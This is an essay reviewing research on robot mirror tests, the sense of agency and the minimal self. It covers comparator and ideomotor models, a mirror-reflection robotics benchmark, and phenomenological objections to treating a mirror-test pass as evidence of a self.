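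Recognition by appearance can also be tested in text. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another change part of it, then asked the first to find the altered part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but depended heavily on which two models were involved. An edit may stand out to any reader because it clashes with the surrounding text, just as a bright sticker stands out on anyone's face. A model would have to find the edits more accurately than an unrelated model reading the same stories to show that it recognizes its own writing.

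### Reflected objects and robot policies

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboDojo-Mirror, a benchmark that tests whether robots can still handle ordinary objects when reflections of those objects are in view. Despite the title, the benchmark doesn't test self-recognition, because the robot never has to identify its own reflection or learn anything about its body.

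The researchers ran five policies on eight simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls and folding clothes. They tested each policy from the same starting layouts with no mirror, one upright mirror, two upright mirrors, or a mirrored tabletop. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the average drop in percentage points.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop |
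|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, and the robots often hit it. To separate the effect of the reflection from that of the obstacle, Liu and colleagues reran WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with matte panels of the same size in the same places. Out of 120 matched trials with one panel, WALL-OSS failed only with the mirror in 9 and only with the matte panel in 4. For Awomo-0.5, the figures were 16 and 7. With two panels, the gap was much larger, at 25 to 2 for WALL-OSS and 42 to 3 for Awomo-0.5.

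These counts also imply success rates for the matte panels, assuming that the mirror trials are the same ones as in the main results.

| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Matte | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one panel | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two panels | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one panel | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two panels | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

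With one panel, most of the drop comes from the panel's presence, which may block the arm or make the scene look unfamiliar. Reflections add only 4 points to the drop for WALL-OSS and 7.5 for Awomo-0.5. With two panels, they add 19 and 32.5 points, respectively. The headline drops therefore overstate the effect of reflections, at least for these two policies and upright mirrors. The mirrored tabletop had no matte control, but it also put no new obstacle in the robot's way.

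Collisions don't explain all the failures. Liu and colleagues looked at trials that succeeded with a matte panel and with no panel but failed with a mirror. In 50% to 88% of these, depending on the policy and the number of mirrors, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the matte panel. On the mirrored tabletop, VPP2's success rate on three grasping tasks fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. In nearly every trial, the robot closed its gripper on nothing and lifted it empty, which suggests it had misjudged the object's position.

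Another experiment shows that a physical obstruction can easily be mistaken for visual confusion. The robot had to push a T-shaped block away from a mirror in which the block and its reflection formed a single outline. For two of the three outlines, VPP2 failed in all five attempts. When the researchers let the simulated arm pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded in all five, with the reflection still in view. It had apparently been pushing in a workable direction, but the mirror had blocked the arm.

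GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, had the smallest drop. Unlike the other four policies, it looks at the images, chooses a gripper position, lets a motion planner carry out the movement and then looks again. It touched the mirrors in 85% of trials with two mirrors, more often than any other policy, but could change its approach afterwards. It separated the T-shaped block from its reflection in all 15 trials. Liu and colleagues ran it only five times per task in each condition, and the 95% interval for its average drop runs from 1.7 to 20.0 points. They also warn against ranking the policies because their time limits and controls differed.

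VPP2's drop was only slightly smaller than WALL-OSS's, even though VPP2 contains something close to a forward model. VPP2 is a world action model, which predicts future images together with its actions, whereas WALL-OSS is a vision-language-action model, which goes directly from images and instructions to movements. Predicting images may not help much if nothing in training has taught the policy that some of the objects it sees can't be touched.

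In a further test, a screen hid the real blocks and cups from the main camera, which could see them only in a mirror. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed the task, even when the prompt explained the mirror. Astra reached a real cup in all 15 trials but completed the task in only two. Its wrist cameras could see some of the objects directly, so it may have reached the cups without using the reflection. The problem also occurs outside simulation. On a real robot arm, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

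### Isolating the reflection

A mirror test for a pretrained model has to distinguish use of the reflection from prior knowledge, compliance with the prompt and guessing. Removing the mirror measures guessing, but only if the model is allowed to answer "I can't tell". The prompt for Dellibarda Varela's robot ruled that answer out. Giving the model a false statement tests compliance, but an experimenter should also put the statement somewhere with less authority than the system prompt, such as on a sign in the room. If the model ignores the sign but obeys the system prompt, it can use the reflection and is deferring to its instructions.

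Hiding part of the reflection works best if nothing else changes. The experimenter could cover the coloured part of the reflected body in some trials and an equally large area of the reflected wall in others. Only covering the body part should make the model less accurate. Varying the body guards against the model relying on prior knowledge, particularly if the experimenter chooses the body's features at random and includes some that are rare on real robots.

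In simulation, an experimenter can also alter the reflection itself and combine several of these controls in one trial. Suppose the robot is red but can't see itself, and the simulator shows its reflection as blue. The prompt states that the robot is green, a second robot in the room is yellow, and most robots in the training data are white. (This example is invented.) Each way of answering then leads to a different cube:

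| How the model chooses | Cube |
|---|---|
| Uses its own reflection | Blue |
| Follows the prompt | Green |
| Mistakes the other robot for itself | Yellow |
| Relies on what robots usually look like | White |
| Guesses | Any of them equally often |

The second robot should also be visible in the mirror, and its reflection should sometimes be nearer than the model's own. Otherwise, a model could choose blue because the nearest figure in the mirror is blue, without checking whether that figure moves when the model moves.

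## Whether a match between prediction and sensation is a sense of agency

Lang and colleagues described the network that predicted their Nao robot's camera image as a model for the sense of agency. Hafner and colleagues similarly proposed that a lower prediction error means a stronger sense of agency. Both proposals rest on the comparator model. If the comparator model is right about people, a robot with a good forward model already has the mechanism behind the sense of agency, whether or not it experiences anything. But a robot probably needs more than a match between prediction and sensation if people do.

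### The case for the comparator

Some of the best evidence for the comparator comes from touch. In the experiment with two robot arms, people's own touch tickled more when it was delayed, which shouldn't happen if moving merely distracted them. Hafner and colleagues cite a similar finding that people perceive a force they generate as weaker than an equal external force.

Delay also affects whether people think they caused something. *A match does not make a sense* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, 2019) reviews experiments in which participants watched the effects of their movements on a screen, sometimes late or in the wrong place. The greater the distortion, the more often participants judged that they hadn't produced what they saw. In another experiment, participants became much worse at recognizing the hand on the screen as theirs when they did not move their own fingers and so had no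 motor command on which to base a prediction.

As Frith proposed, a faulty comparator may also explain some symptoms of schizophrenia. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, report that patients with delusions of outside control seem to rely less on motor predictions and more on cues such as what they see afterwards. They add that the delusions tend to involve actions with strong emotional or moral significance, and rarely trivial ones. A faulty comparator should affect picking up a cup as much as striking someone, so it can't be the whole explanation.

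The brain also has a plausible place for the comparison in the cerebellum, which receives copies of motor commands as well as feedback from muscles and joints, according to Welniarz and colleagues. But it would need both signals just to correct movements, so this anatomy doesn't show that the comparison produces a sense of agency. According to *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, the comparator has good support as a theory of motor control, but it is less clear how much of the sense of agency it explains.

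### What a match leaves out

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues accept that brains and robots can compare predictions with sensations. Their objection is that the result doesn't contain enough information. They define the sense of agency as the feeling that my action caused an event in the outside world. For an action a and an event e, this requires a representation of two facts:

mine(a) and cause(a, e)

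A match provides only

equal(prediction, observation)

This includes no action, owner or cause. A robot can predict a pendulum's swing perfectly without having pushed it.

A comparator might not even represent the equality. It could sort signals into two bins, much as a factory machine sorts nuts from bolts without having a concept of either. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues apply this argument to the robot that learned to damp its own ego-noise, and ask how it could know that the noise was its own. They consider three possibilities:

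- The robot doesn't know. It sorts sounds by how well it predicted them, and the researchers interpret the two groups as "self" and "other".
- The researchers built in the labels, and the robot attaches them to the two groups.
- The robot infers that its own earlier action caused the sound and that it is a distinct entity in the world.

They argue that only a robot that makes this inference could have a sense of agency, which would come from the inference rather than the match. The designers of Nico and TIAGo supplied the category "self", so both robots had built-in labels.

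Researchers can easily miss this step in experiments on adults, because adults make the inference anyway. Changing the match shows when adults' sense of agency weakens, but not everything that produces it, and researchers can't assume that an infant or a robot has whatever else is needed. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues argue that a robot would also need a model of itself and its surroundings, a way to put the match into a form it can reason about, and the ability to infer causes. They expect this list to be incomplete.

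One reply is that a robot can in effect label sounds as its own by how it treats them. It might cancel them, use them to learn about its body and never look for their source elsewhere, all without a word or built-in category for "mine". This is a fair answer to the objection that the robot has no label, but it doesn't show that the robot represents itself as the cause of the sounds.

Research on infants suggests a way to test for the causal step. In a common experiment, researchers tie a baby's limb to a mobile, and the baby moves more once its movements shake the mobile. Many researchers have taken this increase as a sign that the baby has learned the causal relation, but a computer simulation produced the same increase with a simpler mechanism. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues think the baby's behavior after the limb is disconnected from the mobile may be more informative. In a study of babies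 aged three to four and a half months, the group whose brain activity showed surprise at the disconnection also moved more for a while, then less.

An engineer could similarly disconnect a robot from an object it controls. Surprise alone wouldn't show that the robot had made a causal inference, because any forward model that predicted the object's movement from the command would also register an error. The robot's next actions would be better evidence, for example if it tested the connection and then stopped trying to use the object.

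### The feeling and the judgement of agency

Synofzik and colleagues divide the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency automatically registers whether I am the agent and requires no concepts. The judgement of agency is a belief about who acted, which also takes into account background knowledge, such as whether anyone else was in the room. Someone who presses a lift button just as the doors open may feel that they opened the doors, but judge that they didn't.

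They argue that the comparator can't fully explain either the judgement of agency or the feeling of it. The judgement also depends on background knowledge, and the comparator uses only predictions and sensations. The feeling can depend on the outcome, because a pleasant or unpleasant result can change how people perceive the action that led to it. A sense of agency also doesn't always require a comparison. In one experiment, participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When they heard instructions announcing each movement, they reported a strong sense of agency over the hands, although they had sent no motor command.

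Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain combines several cues and gives the more reliable ones more weight. In the standard version of this theory, each cue's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance, as with TIAGo's joint sensors and camera. In an invented example, an action scores 0.2 based on the motor prediction and 0.9 based on the visible outcome, on a scale from 0 ("not mine") to 1 ("mine"). If the cues' variances are 0.01 and 0.04, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined score is 0.34. If the motor prediction becomes noisier and its variance rises to 0.16, the weights swap and the combined score rises to 0.76.

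People can also judge that they caused an outcome without feeling agency over it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants pressed a key to instruct a computer, which then acted and produced an outcome. The researchers measured the feeling of agency by temporal binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are. By this measure, participants felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. Yet they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. This interpretation depends on temporal binding being a good measure of the feeling of agency, which other researchers dispute.

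### Testing goals against predictions

People usually predict the result they want, so it is hard to tell whether the sense of agency depends on the prediction or the desire. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, tried to separate the two in two experiments with 16 participants each. Participants moved a pen quickly across a tablet to hit a target on a screen. A cover hid their hands, and the cursor was invisible during the movement. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but in some trials the colour was false. After some of the 480 trials, participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 to 100.

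The researchers compared the comparator model with an ideomotor model, in which people select movements by the effects they want and the sense of agency depends on whether those effects occur.

| Movement | Colour shown | Agency on the comparator model | Agency on the ideomotor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red | Low | Low |
| Miss | Red | High | Low |
| Miss | Green | Low | High |

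The next table shows how closely the ratings followed each pattern. A larger coefficient means a stronger effect in the direction the model predicts. The Bayes factor is the probability of the ratings under the ideomotor model divided by their probability under the comparator model.

| Misses included | Ideomotor coefficient | Comparator coefficient | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, up to 40 pixels | 10.4 | −1.9 | 4 × 10¹¹⁶ |
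| Experiment 2, up to 40 pixels | 19.3 | 0.6 | 6 × 10¹²⁵ |
| Experiment 2, 40 to 80 pixels | 18.0 | 4.6 | 2 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Experiment 2, 80 to 120 pixels | 19.2 | 6.9 | 4 × 10⁹² |

Participants felt responsible when the target turned green, and whether they had really hit it made little or no difference. The Bayes factors make this look more certain for people in general than it is, because the analysis assumed that the colour affected all 16 participants equally. The agreement between the two experiments is more persuasive.

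A more serious problem is that the participants may have predicted a hit every time, even though they missed in 69% of trials in the first experiment and 76% in the second. If they sent the right command but their muscles carried it out inexactly, the prediction based on the efference copy would still have been a hit. The prediction would then have matched the goal, and both models would predict the observed ratings.

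Schreiner and colleagues answer a related objection, that the predictions may have been too imprecise to reveal small errors. They point out that the ideomotor model also did better for wide misses, and that a miss's distance from the target added nothing once they had accounted for colour. However, they tested for a single effect of distance across both colours. Under the comparator model, a wider miss should weaken agency after green but not after red, when it could even strengthen agency, so the effects could cancel out. The comparator coefficient did rise with distance, perhaps because participants noticed some wide misses, or perhaps only because the balance of hits and misses differed between comparisons.

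The ratings also measured a judgement of responsibility rather than the feeling of agency, and people may take credit for good outcomes, a bias that Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. The judgement was about a colour on a screen, not about the movement. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, had already argued that the comparator is not a satisfactory model of the sense of agency. According to Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, Christensen and Grünbaum thought the comparator might at best apply to agency over movements and was unlikely to predict outside effects.

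Other experiments show that goals influence judgements of agency, but they don't rule out a role for predictions. When participants used keys to steer a dot to a target, their sense of agency rose if a computer blocked every keypress in the wrong direction, although this reduced their actual control. But Didion and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a high level of computer assistance reduced the sense of agency even when it helped people reach their goals. In a 2005 experiment by Sato and Yasuda, each key normally produced its own tone. When participants pressed the wrong key, they felt less agency if the tone wasn't the one that key usually produced, which suggests that predictions matter too.

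### Magicians and the origin of a choice

*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) examines where a person's goals come from, which the experiments by Schreiner and colleagues did not. It analyses "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator's choice, or its outcome, while the spectator still feels free. This theoretical paper distinguishes agency over a decision, over the action that carries it out and over the outcome. Someone who follows an instruction to pick up a particular object may feel in control of the action and its result, but not of the decision.

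Different tricks affect different parts of this sequence. In the Position Force, the magician places one card where spectators are more likely to choose it. The spectator still compares the cards and reaches for one, so the action and its effect can match perfectly even though the magician influenced the choice. In the Criss-Cross Force, the spectator cuts the deck wherever they like, but the cut doesn't determine which card the magician reveals. Many spectators still feel they controlled the outcome. They can't have predicted which card would appear, so this sense of control doesn't depend on a match with a detailed sensory prediction.

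Toida calls the link between a choice and its apparent author "authorship binding", but proposes no way to measure it. The main contribution is therefore to distinguish a match between prediction and sensation from having made the choice, which neither the comparator nor the ideomotor model does. A match can't establish that a choice was one's own, because it occurs after the choice and would be the same whoever had made the choice.

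### A robot with predictions but no goals

On the comparator model, a robot that only babbles and learns from the results has the mechanism for a sense of agency whenever its predictions succeed. On Synofzik and colleagues' account, it might have something that works like the feeling of agency, but not the judgement of agency. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues would require it to infer that its commands caused what it sensed, but it wouldn't need a goal to do so. On the ideomotor model, it has no sense of agency because it isn't trying to produce any effect. *From action intentions to action effects* describes an influential view in which agency also depends on goals, because it implies a mechanism that has them and controls actions to achieve them.

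An engineer could easily give the robot a goal. The goal wouldn't be the robot's own, but the participants in Schreiner and colleagues' experiments also aimed at the targets because the researchers told them to. So these experiments give no reason to deny a robot agency over its actions just because someone else chose its target. On Toida's account, the robot would instead lack agency over the decision.

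Comparing observations with goals doesn't resolve Zaadnoordijk and colleagues' objection, however. A thermostat compares the temperature it senses with its set temperature, and the two can match because someone has lit a fire. The relation equal(goal, observation) doesn't specify what caused the observation, and neither does equal(prediction, observation).

In active inference, goals and predictions are harder to separate. TIAGo's goal shifted its belief about its posture toward the target before its arm got there, so its prediction partly reflected where the arm was meant to go. Kahl and Kopp similarly describe an intention as a strong, stable prediction with high precision. The experiments with false colours tested predictions based on a motor command, so they don't count against a theory in which the goal is itself a prediction.

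### The double comparator

Roboticists have answered the claim that a match isn't enough. Butz and colleagues, citing both TIAGo's program and Zaadnoordijk and colleagues' paper, describe a "double comparator". The first comparator uses prediction errors to track the body and handle disturbances. The second monitors whether predictions and sensations agree, including in their timing, and accumulates evidence that the robot produced what it senses. Butz and colleagues suggest that it should also take into account how uncertain each explanation is, and they stress that agency depends on learning causes.

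TIAGo's program has two comparators. The first consists of the errors that correct the robot's posture. The second combines a classifier, which Lanillos and colleagues trained in advance, with a running total of evidence. Both parts are further tests of agreement, so the second comparator, as built, mostly adds more matches. A hundred matches are better evidence than one that the agreement isn't accidental, which makes the robot's decisions more reliable, but they still don't represent a command as the cause of a movement.

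A second comparator that weighed causes would go further. Butz and colleagues point to a Bayesian model that explains people's ratings of body ownership by comparing two hypotheses: that the signals have a common cause, and that they have separate causes. If d is the delay between two signals, then

P(common | d) = p(d | common) P(common) / [p(d | common) P(common) + p(d | separate) P(separate)]

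Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If a short delay is four times as probable with a common cause as without one, observing it raises the probability of a common cause to 0.8. If a long delay is only a tenth as probable with a common cause as without one, observing it lowers that probability to 0.09. (Both ratios are invented.) Nico's program also compared rival explanations, so in this respect it was closer than TIAGo to what Zaadnoordijk and colleagues want.

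Two events can have a common cause without one causing the other. If one timer triggers a robot's command to move its arm and also switches on a lamp, the arm's movement did not turn on the lamp. The robot could test this by moving at random times, as Stoytchev's did, and checking whether the lamp still came on after each movement. The mine(a) part, which labels a command as the robot's own, is harder to assess. Every command in the robot's record is its own, so the label adds information only if the robot also represents other agents' actions.

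The robot would also have to use what it inferred. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* criticizes an earlier multilevel comparator model for not explaining how a sense of agency would influence later decisions. A double comparator would largely meet this objection if the robot could use the inferred cause in a new task, for example by keeping still to prevent a lamp from coming on. If it only produces a higher or lower score for "self", it is still just classifying signals.

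### Which human measures work for robots

Temporal binding is the hardest of the common measures to apply to a robot. A robot can record exactly when it acted and when the effect occurred, so it has no reason to perceive the interval between them as shorter than it was. Butz and colleagues say that researchers could make only an indirect comparison, using the robot's processing time and the complexity of its computations. But a program may run faster for many reasons unrelated to agency.

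An engineer could make a robot show temporal binding by having it estimate the interval between an action and its effect from noisy signals and an expectation of how quickly effects follow causes. If the signals indicate 250 milliseconds, the robot expects 100 and it weights the two equally, it will estimate 175. This would show that the robot assumed a causal link, and binding in people may show little more than that. Toida cites studies in which binding also occurred with mechanical causes, and others in which it didn't differ between voluntary and passive movements. Hafner and colleagues list modelling temporal binding among the open problems for an artificial self.

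Spatial binding is easier to apply to robots. In the stylus experiments, people perceive the dot as shifted toward their hand and their hand as shifted toward the dot. A robot that estimates both positions from noisy sensors could make the same error, and a researcher could read the size of the error directly from the program. Butz and colleagues suggest that the weaker sense of agency people have when the dot's direction is reversed corresponds to a change in a robot's prediction error.

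Drift in felt hand position can also be measured in robots, as the robot version of the rubber hand illusion showed. Butz and colleagues propose producing the drift by displacing a dot that the robot controls, which would connect the measure to action. The size of the drift depends on the weight the robot gives its joint sensors, which an engineer can adjust. A resemblance to human drift is therefore informative only if the engineer fixed that weight beforehand.

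Drift doesn't test the double comparator's second process. Hafner and colleagues report that the similar patterns in people and the robot suggested that both blend conflicting errors rather than choose between two hypotheses. Butz and colleagues therefore attribute drift to the first comparator. So a robot could show drift much like a person's without being able to infer who or what had moved its hand.

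### The three-arm test

Butz and colleagues propose a test in which a robot has to find out which of three arms on a screen is its own. The other two are fake, and the robot's joint sensors are too noisy to tell them apart. A hammer appears above one arm. The robot should raise a finger, see which arm responds, and move its arm away only if the hammer is above it. They present this as an idea for an experiment and report no results.

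Raising the finger is useful only because it gives the robot information, since the movement itself does not avoid the hammer. Suppose the robot loses 9 points for being hit, 2 for moving its arm away and 0.5 for raising a finger. The table shows the average number of points lost with each strategy, using these invented values.

| Strategy | One-in-three chance that the hammer is above the robot's arm | 2% chance |
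|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 3.00 | 0.18 |
| Move the arm away at once | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Raise a finger, then decide | 1.17 | 0.54 |

The robot should therefore raise a finger when it is uncertain, but stay still if better joint readings have made it nearly sure that it is safe. An experimenter could vary the sensor noise to test whether the robot moves its finger to get information or simply whenever it sees a hammer.

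The test meets some of the objections to a simple match, because the robot needs a goal and has to use what it learns. However, a short script could pass the basic version by wiggling a finger, choosing the arm that moves on time and withdrawing it if the hammer is overhead. Stoytchev's timing method would be enough for choosing the arm. The test would be harder if the fake arms raised the same finger slightly later, because the robot would have to check the timing or try a less predictable movement. If the fake arms copied the robot's arm perfectly, no finger movement would help, and given the penalties above, the robot should move its arm away at once.

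An experimenter could also raise the robot's finger. If the robot's joint sensors register the movement, the robot should use that movement to identify its own arm, but should not conclude that it raised the finger itself. This would test body ownership and agency separately, whereas in the original version the robot identifies its arm from a movement it caused.

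## Whether passing shows a minimal self

A robot might find its own arm among three on a screen, reach for a mark on its face and correctly infer that its own command moved its hand. Researchers could agree that it did all this and still disagree about whether it has a minimal self. Some think a minimal self consists of functions like these. Others think it is a feature of experience, or that only something with a living body could have one.

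### A self made of functions

Butz and colleagues leave experience out of their account of a robot's self, partly because people perceive and act without awareness much of the time. They draw on "The Active Self", a German research programme that studied the human minimal self and what an artificial one would need.

This approach's main advantage is that researchers can test its claims. They can disturb a robot's movements, or its view of its hand, and check whether its errors resemble a person's. The approach also fits what happens when people lose one of these functions. Someone with asomatognosia experiences part of their body as not belonging to them, and the patients in Frith's account feel that someone else controls their movements. Both conditions change a person's sense of self, so the functions are plausibly part of a self, even if they aren't all of it.

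Butz and colleagues argue that a robot's model of itself would be more convincingly human-like if it could reproduce all the relevant experiments, from the rubber hand illusion to the mirror test, rather than only one. The robots in their examples don't do this, because each ran a program for a single task.

More recently, Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, simulated a humanoid robot lying on its back under a rotating mobile, like a baby in a cot. While the robot moved its arms at random, one network learned which parts of the camera image varied with its joint readings. A second network used the result to predict how the robot's joint readings and its view of its body would change. The second network learned faster when the first was already in place, which supports Demirel and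 colleagues' assumption that a robot should find its body before it learns a forward model.

Manneschi and colleagues present this as a framework for a minimal robotic self. They write that the first network provides an "anoetic" sense of ownership, meaning that the self is experienced as distinct but without any insight. Their evidence is the networks' pixel accuracy in separating the robot's body from the mobile. This supports the claim that the networks can distinguish the two, but it can't support the claim that the self is experienced.

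Butz and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They set experience aside, yet they describe the second part of their double comparator as a monitoring system that works "to induce subjective body ownership and agency". Their best evidence for this is the Bayesian model of people's ownership ratings. The model links the mechanism to experience in people, who already have experiences, so it leaves open whether the same mechanism would produce any in a robot. Butz and colleagues accept that current models can't address human experience directly.

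### A self that is only a model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that there are no selves, only systems that contain models of themselves. Such a self-model is what he calls transparent, meaning that the system can't recognize it as a model, so the system takes itself to be the self that the model describes. This theory is attractive to roboticists because it implies that they don't have to build a self in addition to the right kind of self-model.

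TIAGo's forward model predicts where the robot's hand will appear, and nothing in the program represents that model as a model. The same is true of a chess program's evaluation of the board, so the lack of such a representation can't by itself explain why it feels like something to be a person. Metzinger's theory is about conscious self-models, so a robot would also need whatever makes a model conscious.

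Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, object to the claim that there are no selves. They argue that Metzinger defines a self as a persisting substance that owns experiences and initiates actions, a definition they find mainly among people who want to deny that selves exist. Most theorists of the past century meant something less demanding by "self". This is a good reply to the denial, but it doesn't affect his proposal that a model produces the feeling of being someone.

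### The first-person character of experience

Phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, also reject the idea of a self as a thing that has experiences. For Day and Zahavi, the minimal self is the first-personal character of experience, which they call "for-me-ness". If two people have headaches, each feels their own and can only see or hear about the other's. Day and Zahavi stress that for-me-ness is not an extra sensation alongside the pain.

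Phenomenologists call this feature pre-reflective self-consciousness, because it is there before anyone thinks about their experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* distinguishes it from inspecting one's own thoughts, telling one's life story and recognizing oneself in a mirror. The philosopher Dorothée Legrand and others add that perceiving an object separates the perceiver from the thing perceived, so object perception is a poor model for this most basic awareness.

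One argument for the view starts from the theory that a mental state becomes conscious when a second state monitors it. If the second state also has to be conscious, it needs a third to monitor it, and so on without end. Supporters of the theory avoid this regress by allowing the second state to be unconscious. Phenomenologists reply that it is then unclear why adding one unconscious state to another should make either conscious.

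This objection applies directly to the double comparator, in which one process checks the results of another. Its defenders could reply that a whole often has properties its parts lack, just as water is liquid although no single water molecule is. That answers the general point, but physicists can explain how molecules produce a liquid, and nobody has a comparable explanation of how comparators would produce experience.

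The phenomenological view also has an explanatory gap. Even if first-person character is simply part of what experience is, we still don't know which physical systems have experiences. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel finds the idea of awareness without an object too mysterious, and proposes that a conscious state represents itself as well as the world. He admits this would be a very unusual kind of representation.

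### From a mirror to a self

The phenomenological case against mirror tests fits into five steps:

1. To pass a mirror test, a subject has to identify a figure that it sees as itself.
2. It can get this identification wrong.
3. Being aware of oneself as the subject of an experience involves no identification, so nobody can get it wrong in that way.
4. A pass therefore shows a different ability from the awareness that makes up a minimal self.
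5. A subject that fails may still have a minimal self.

Boyle supports the claim about identification, arguing that recognizing oneself in a mirror takes both awareness of one's body and "objective self-awareness", the capacity for thoughts like "that's me". This seems right for people, but a robot can reach for a mark without any such thought. The Nao's program, for example, never checked whose face was in view. A robot's pass may therefore show even less than is assumed in the argument, because the robot may not have identified anything as itself.

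Self-identification can go wrong. TIAGo would accept a perfectly synchronized partner as itself. The physicist Ernst Mach made the opposite mistake when he got on a bus and at first took his own reflection in a mirror for a shabby-looking schoolmaster.

The third step needs more explanation. Suppose someone sees a torn coat reflected in a shop window and thinks "my coat is torn". They have combined two beliefs:

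a has a torn coat, and I am a

Someone who sees a reflection and judges something about their own coat relies on two beliefs, one about the coat of the person in the reflection and the other that they are that person. If the reflection is really of someone standing next to them, the first belief is true and the second is false. "I feel hungry" doesn't depend on identifying someone in this way. The speaker might really be thirsty, but they can't have noticed that somebody was hungry and picked the wrong person. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the point to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Sydney Shoemaker, among others. The person in the coat example is aware of themselves as an object, while the person in the hunger example is aware of themselves as a subject.

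Shoemaker also argued that not all self-awareness can depend on identifying someone as oneself. To identify the figure in a mirror as myself, I have to know something about myself to compare it with, for example that I am raising my arm. If I could know that only by identifying someone as me, I would need another fact about myself to do so, and then another. Recognizing oneself in a mirror therefore depends on some self-knowledge that doesn't come from identification.

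A robot has something that plays the same role. TIAGo compared the movement it saw with its own joint readings, and it didn't need to identify whose joints they were, because its sensors were connected only to its own arm. A phone's battery indicator is just as safe from misidentification, since it can measure only the phone's own battery. Immunity to this kind of error doesn't require experience, so finding it in a robot's program is no evidence of a subject. The immunity also depends on the wiring, because if an engineer connected TIAGo's program to the sensors of another robot's arm, the program would treat that arm's posture as its own.

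Some people with schizophrenia seem to be exceptions to the third step, because they report that thoughts in their minds belong to someone else. Phenomenologists reply that the patients still experience these thoughts in their own stream of consciousness, which is why they complain about them, but are wrong about who produced them. The reply is convincing, but it limits the immunity to the question of who is having an experience. People can be wrong about whether they caused a movement, and in the rubber hand illusion they are wrong about which hand is theirs. The two camps are therefore describing different things, since people can be mistaken about the agency and ownership that make up the functional minimal self, but not in the same way about the phenomenological minimal self.

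Even given the fourth step, a pass can be relevant in some cases. Phenomenologists hold that explicit self-recognition depends on pre-reflective self-consciousness, so a chimpanzee that consciously thinks "that's me" must have a minimal self. But this inference assumes that the chimpanzee is conscious, which touching a mark doesn't establish. Most people accept that assumption for chimpanzees on other grounds, whereas for robots it is the question in dispute.

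Tanaka (2026), in *Aidification of the self*, makes a similar case about Alter3, a humanoid robot that researchers connected to the language model GPT-4. Alter3 correctly judged whether movements in a mirror came from its own commands, and it reacted defensively when someone threatened its rubber hand. Tanaka objects that judging that one caused a movement differs from the sense, before any reflection, of having caused it. Owning a hand is also only a small part of what it means for experiences to be one's own. A simpler objection is that GPT-4 had learned from text how people react to threats, which alone could explain the defensive movements.

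The last step, that failing the test doesn't show the absence of a minimal self, is well supported. Gallup has argued that creatures that can't pass the mark test lack conscious experience, a claim Zahavi (2014) criticizes. Gallup's view implies that a one-year-old who ignores the rouge on their nose would feel no pain. The functional view doesn't support Gallup either, since the experiments with touch and live video suggest that infants have some of the relevant functions long before they can pass.

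Passing may instead mark the beginning of a more social kind of self-awareness. Zahavi suggests that recognizing one's own face often has a distinctive social dimension for people. In *The uncanny mirror*, Rochat and Zahavi describe seeing one's reflection as deeply unsettling, which fits the embarrassment toddlers show at about the age they begin to pass. None of the robots in mirror tests had to learn that the face in the mirror is the one others see.

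### Losing ownership and agency while still having experiences

If the minimal self consisted only of agency and body ownership, nobody could lose both and still have a minimal self. Reports by people who have taken 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic drug, are relevant evidence. Day and Zahavi analysed 411 of them, nearly all from a public online database. About 54% described some loss or disruption of the self, and about 9% described losing body ownership or bodily agency. One person wrote that they no longer had a body and were "made entirely of thought".

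These people were still having intense experiences, so their minimal self remained on the phenomenological definition, but they had lost part or all of it on the functional definition. The reports therefore suggest that experience can continue without the functions. They can't show whether the functions can occur without experience, which is the question for robots.

Some philosophers think these drugs can remove even the phenomenological minimal self. Chris Letheby argues that certain 5-MeO-DMT experiences lack for-me-ness entirely. Raphaël Millière also calls such states selfless, but in more recent work he accepts that every conscious state has for-me-ness. He just doesn't think it should be called "self-consciousness". Day and Zahavi rightly say that their remaining disagreement with Millière is about words, whereas they disagree with Letheby about what the experiences were like.

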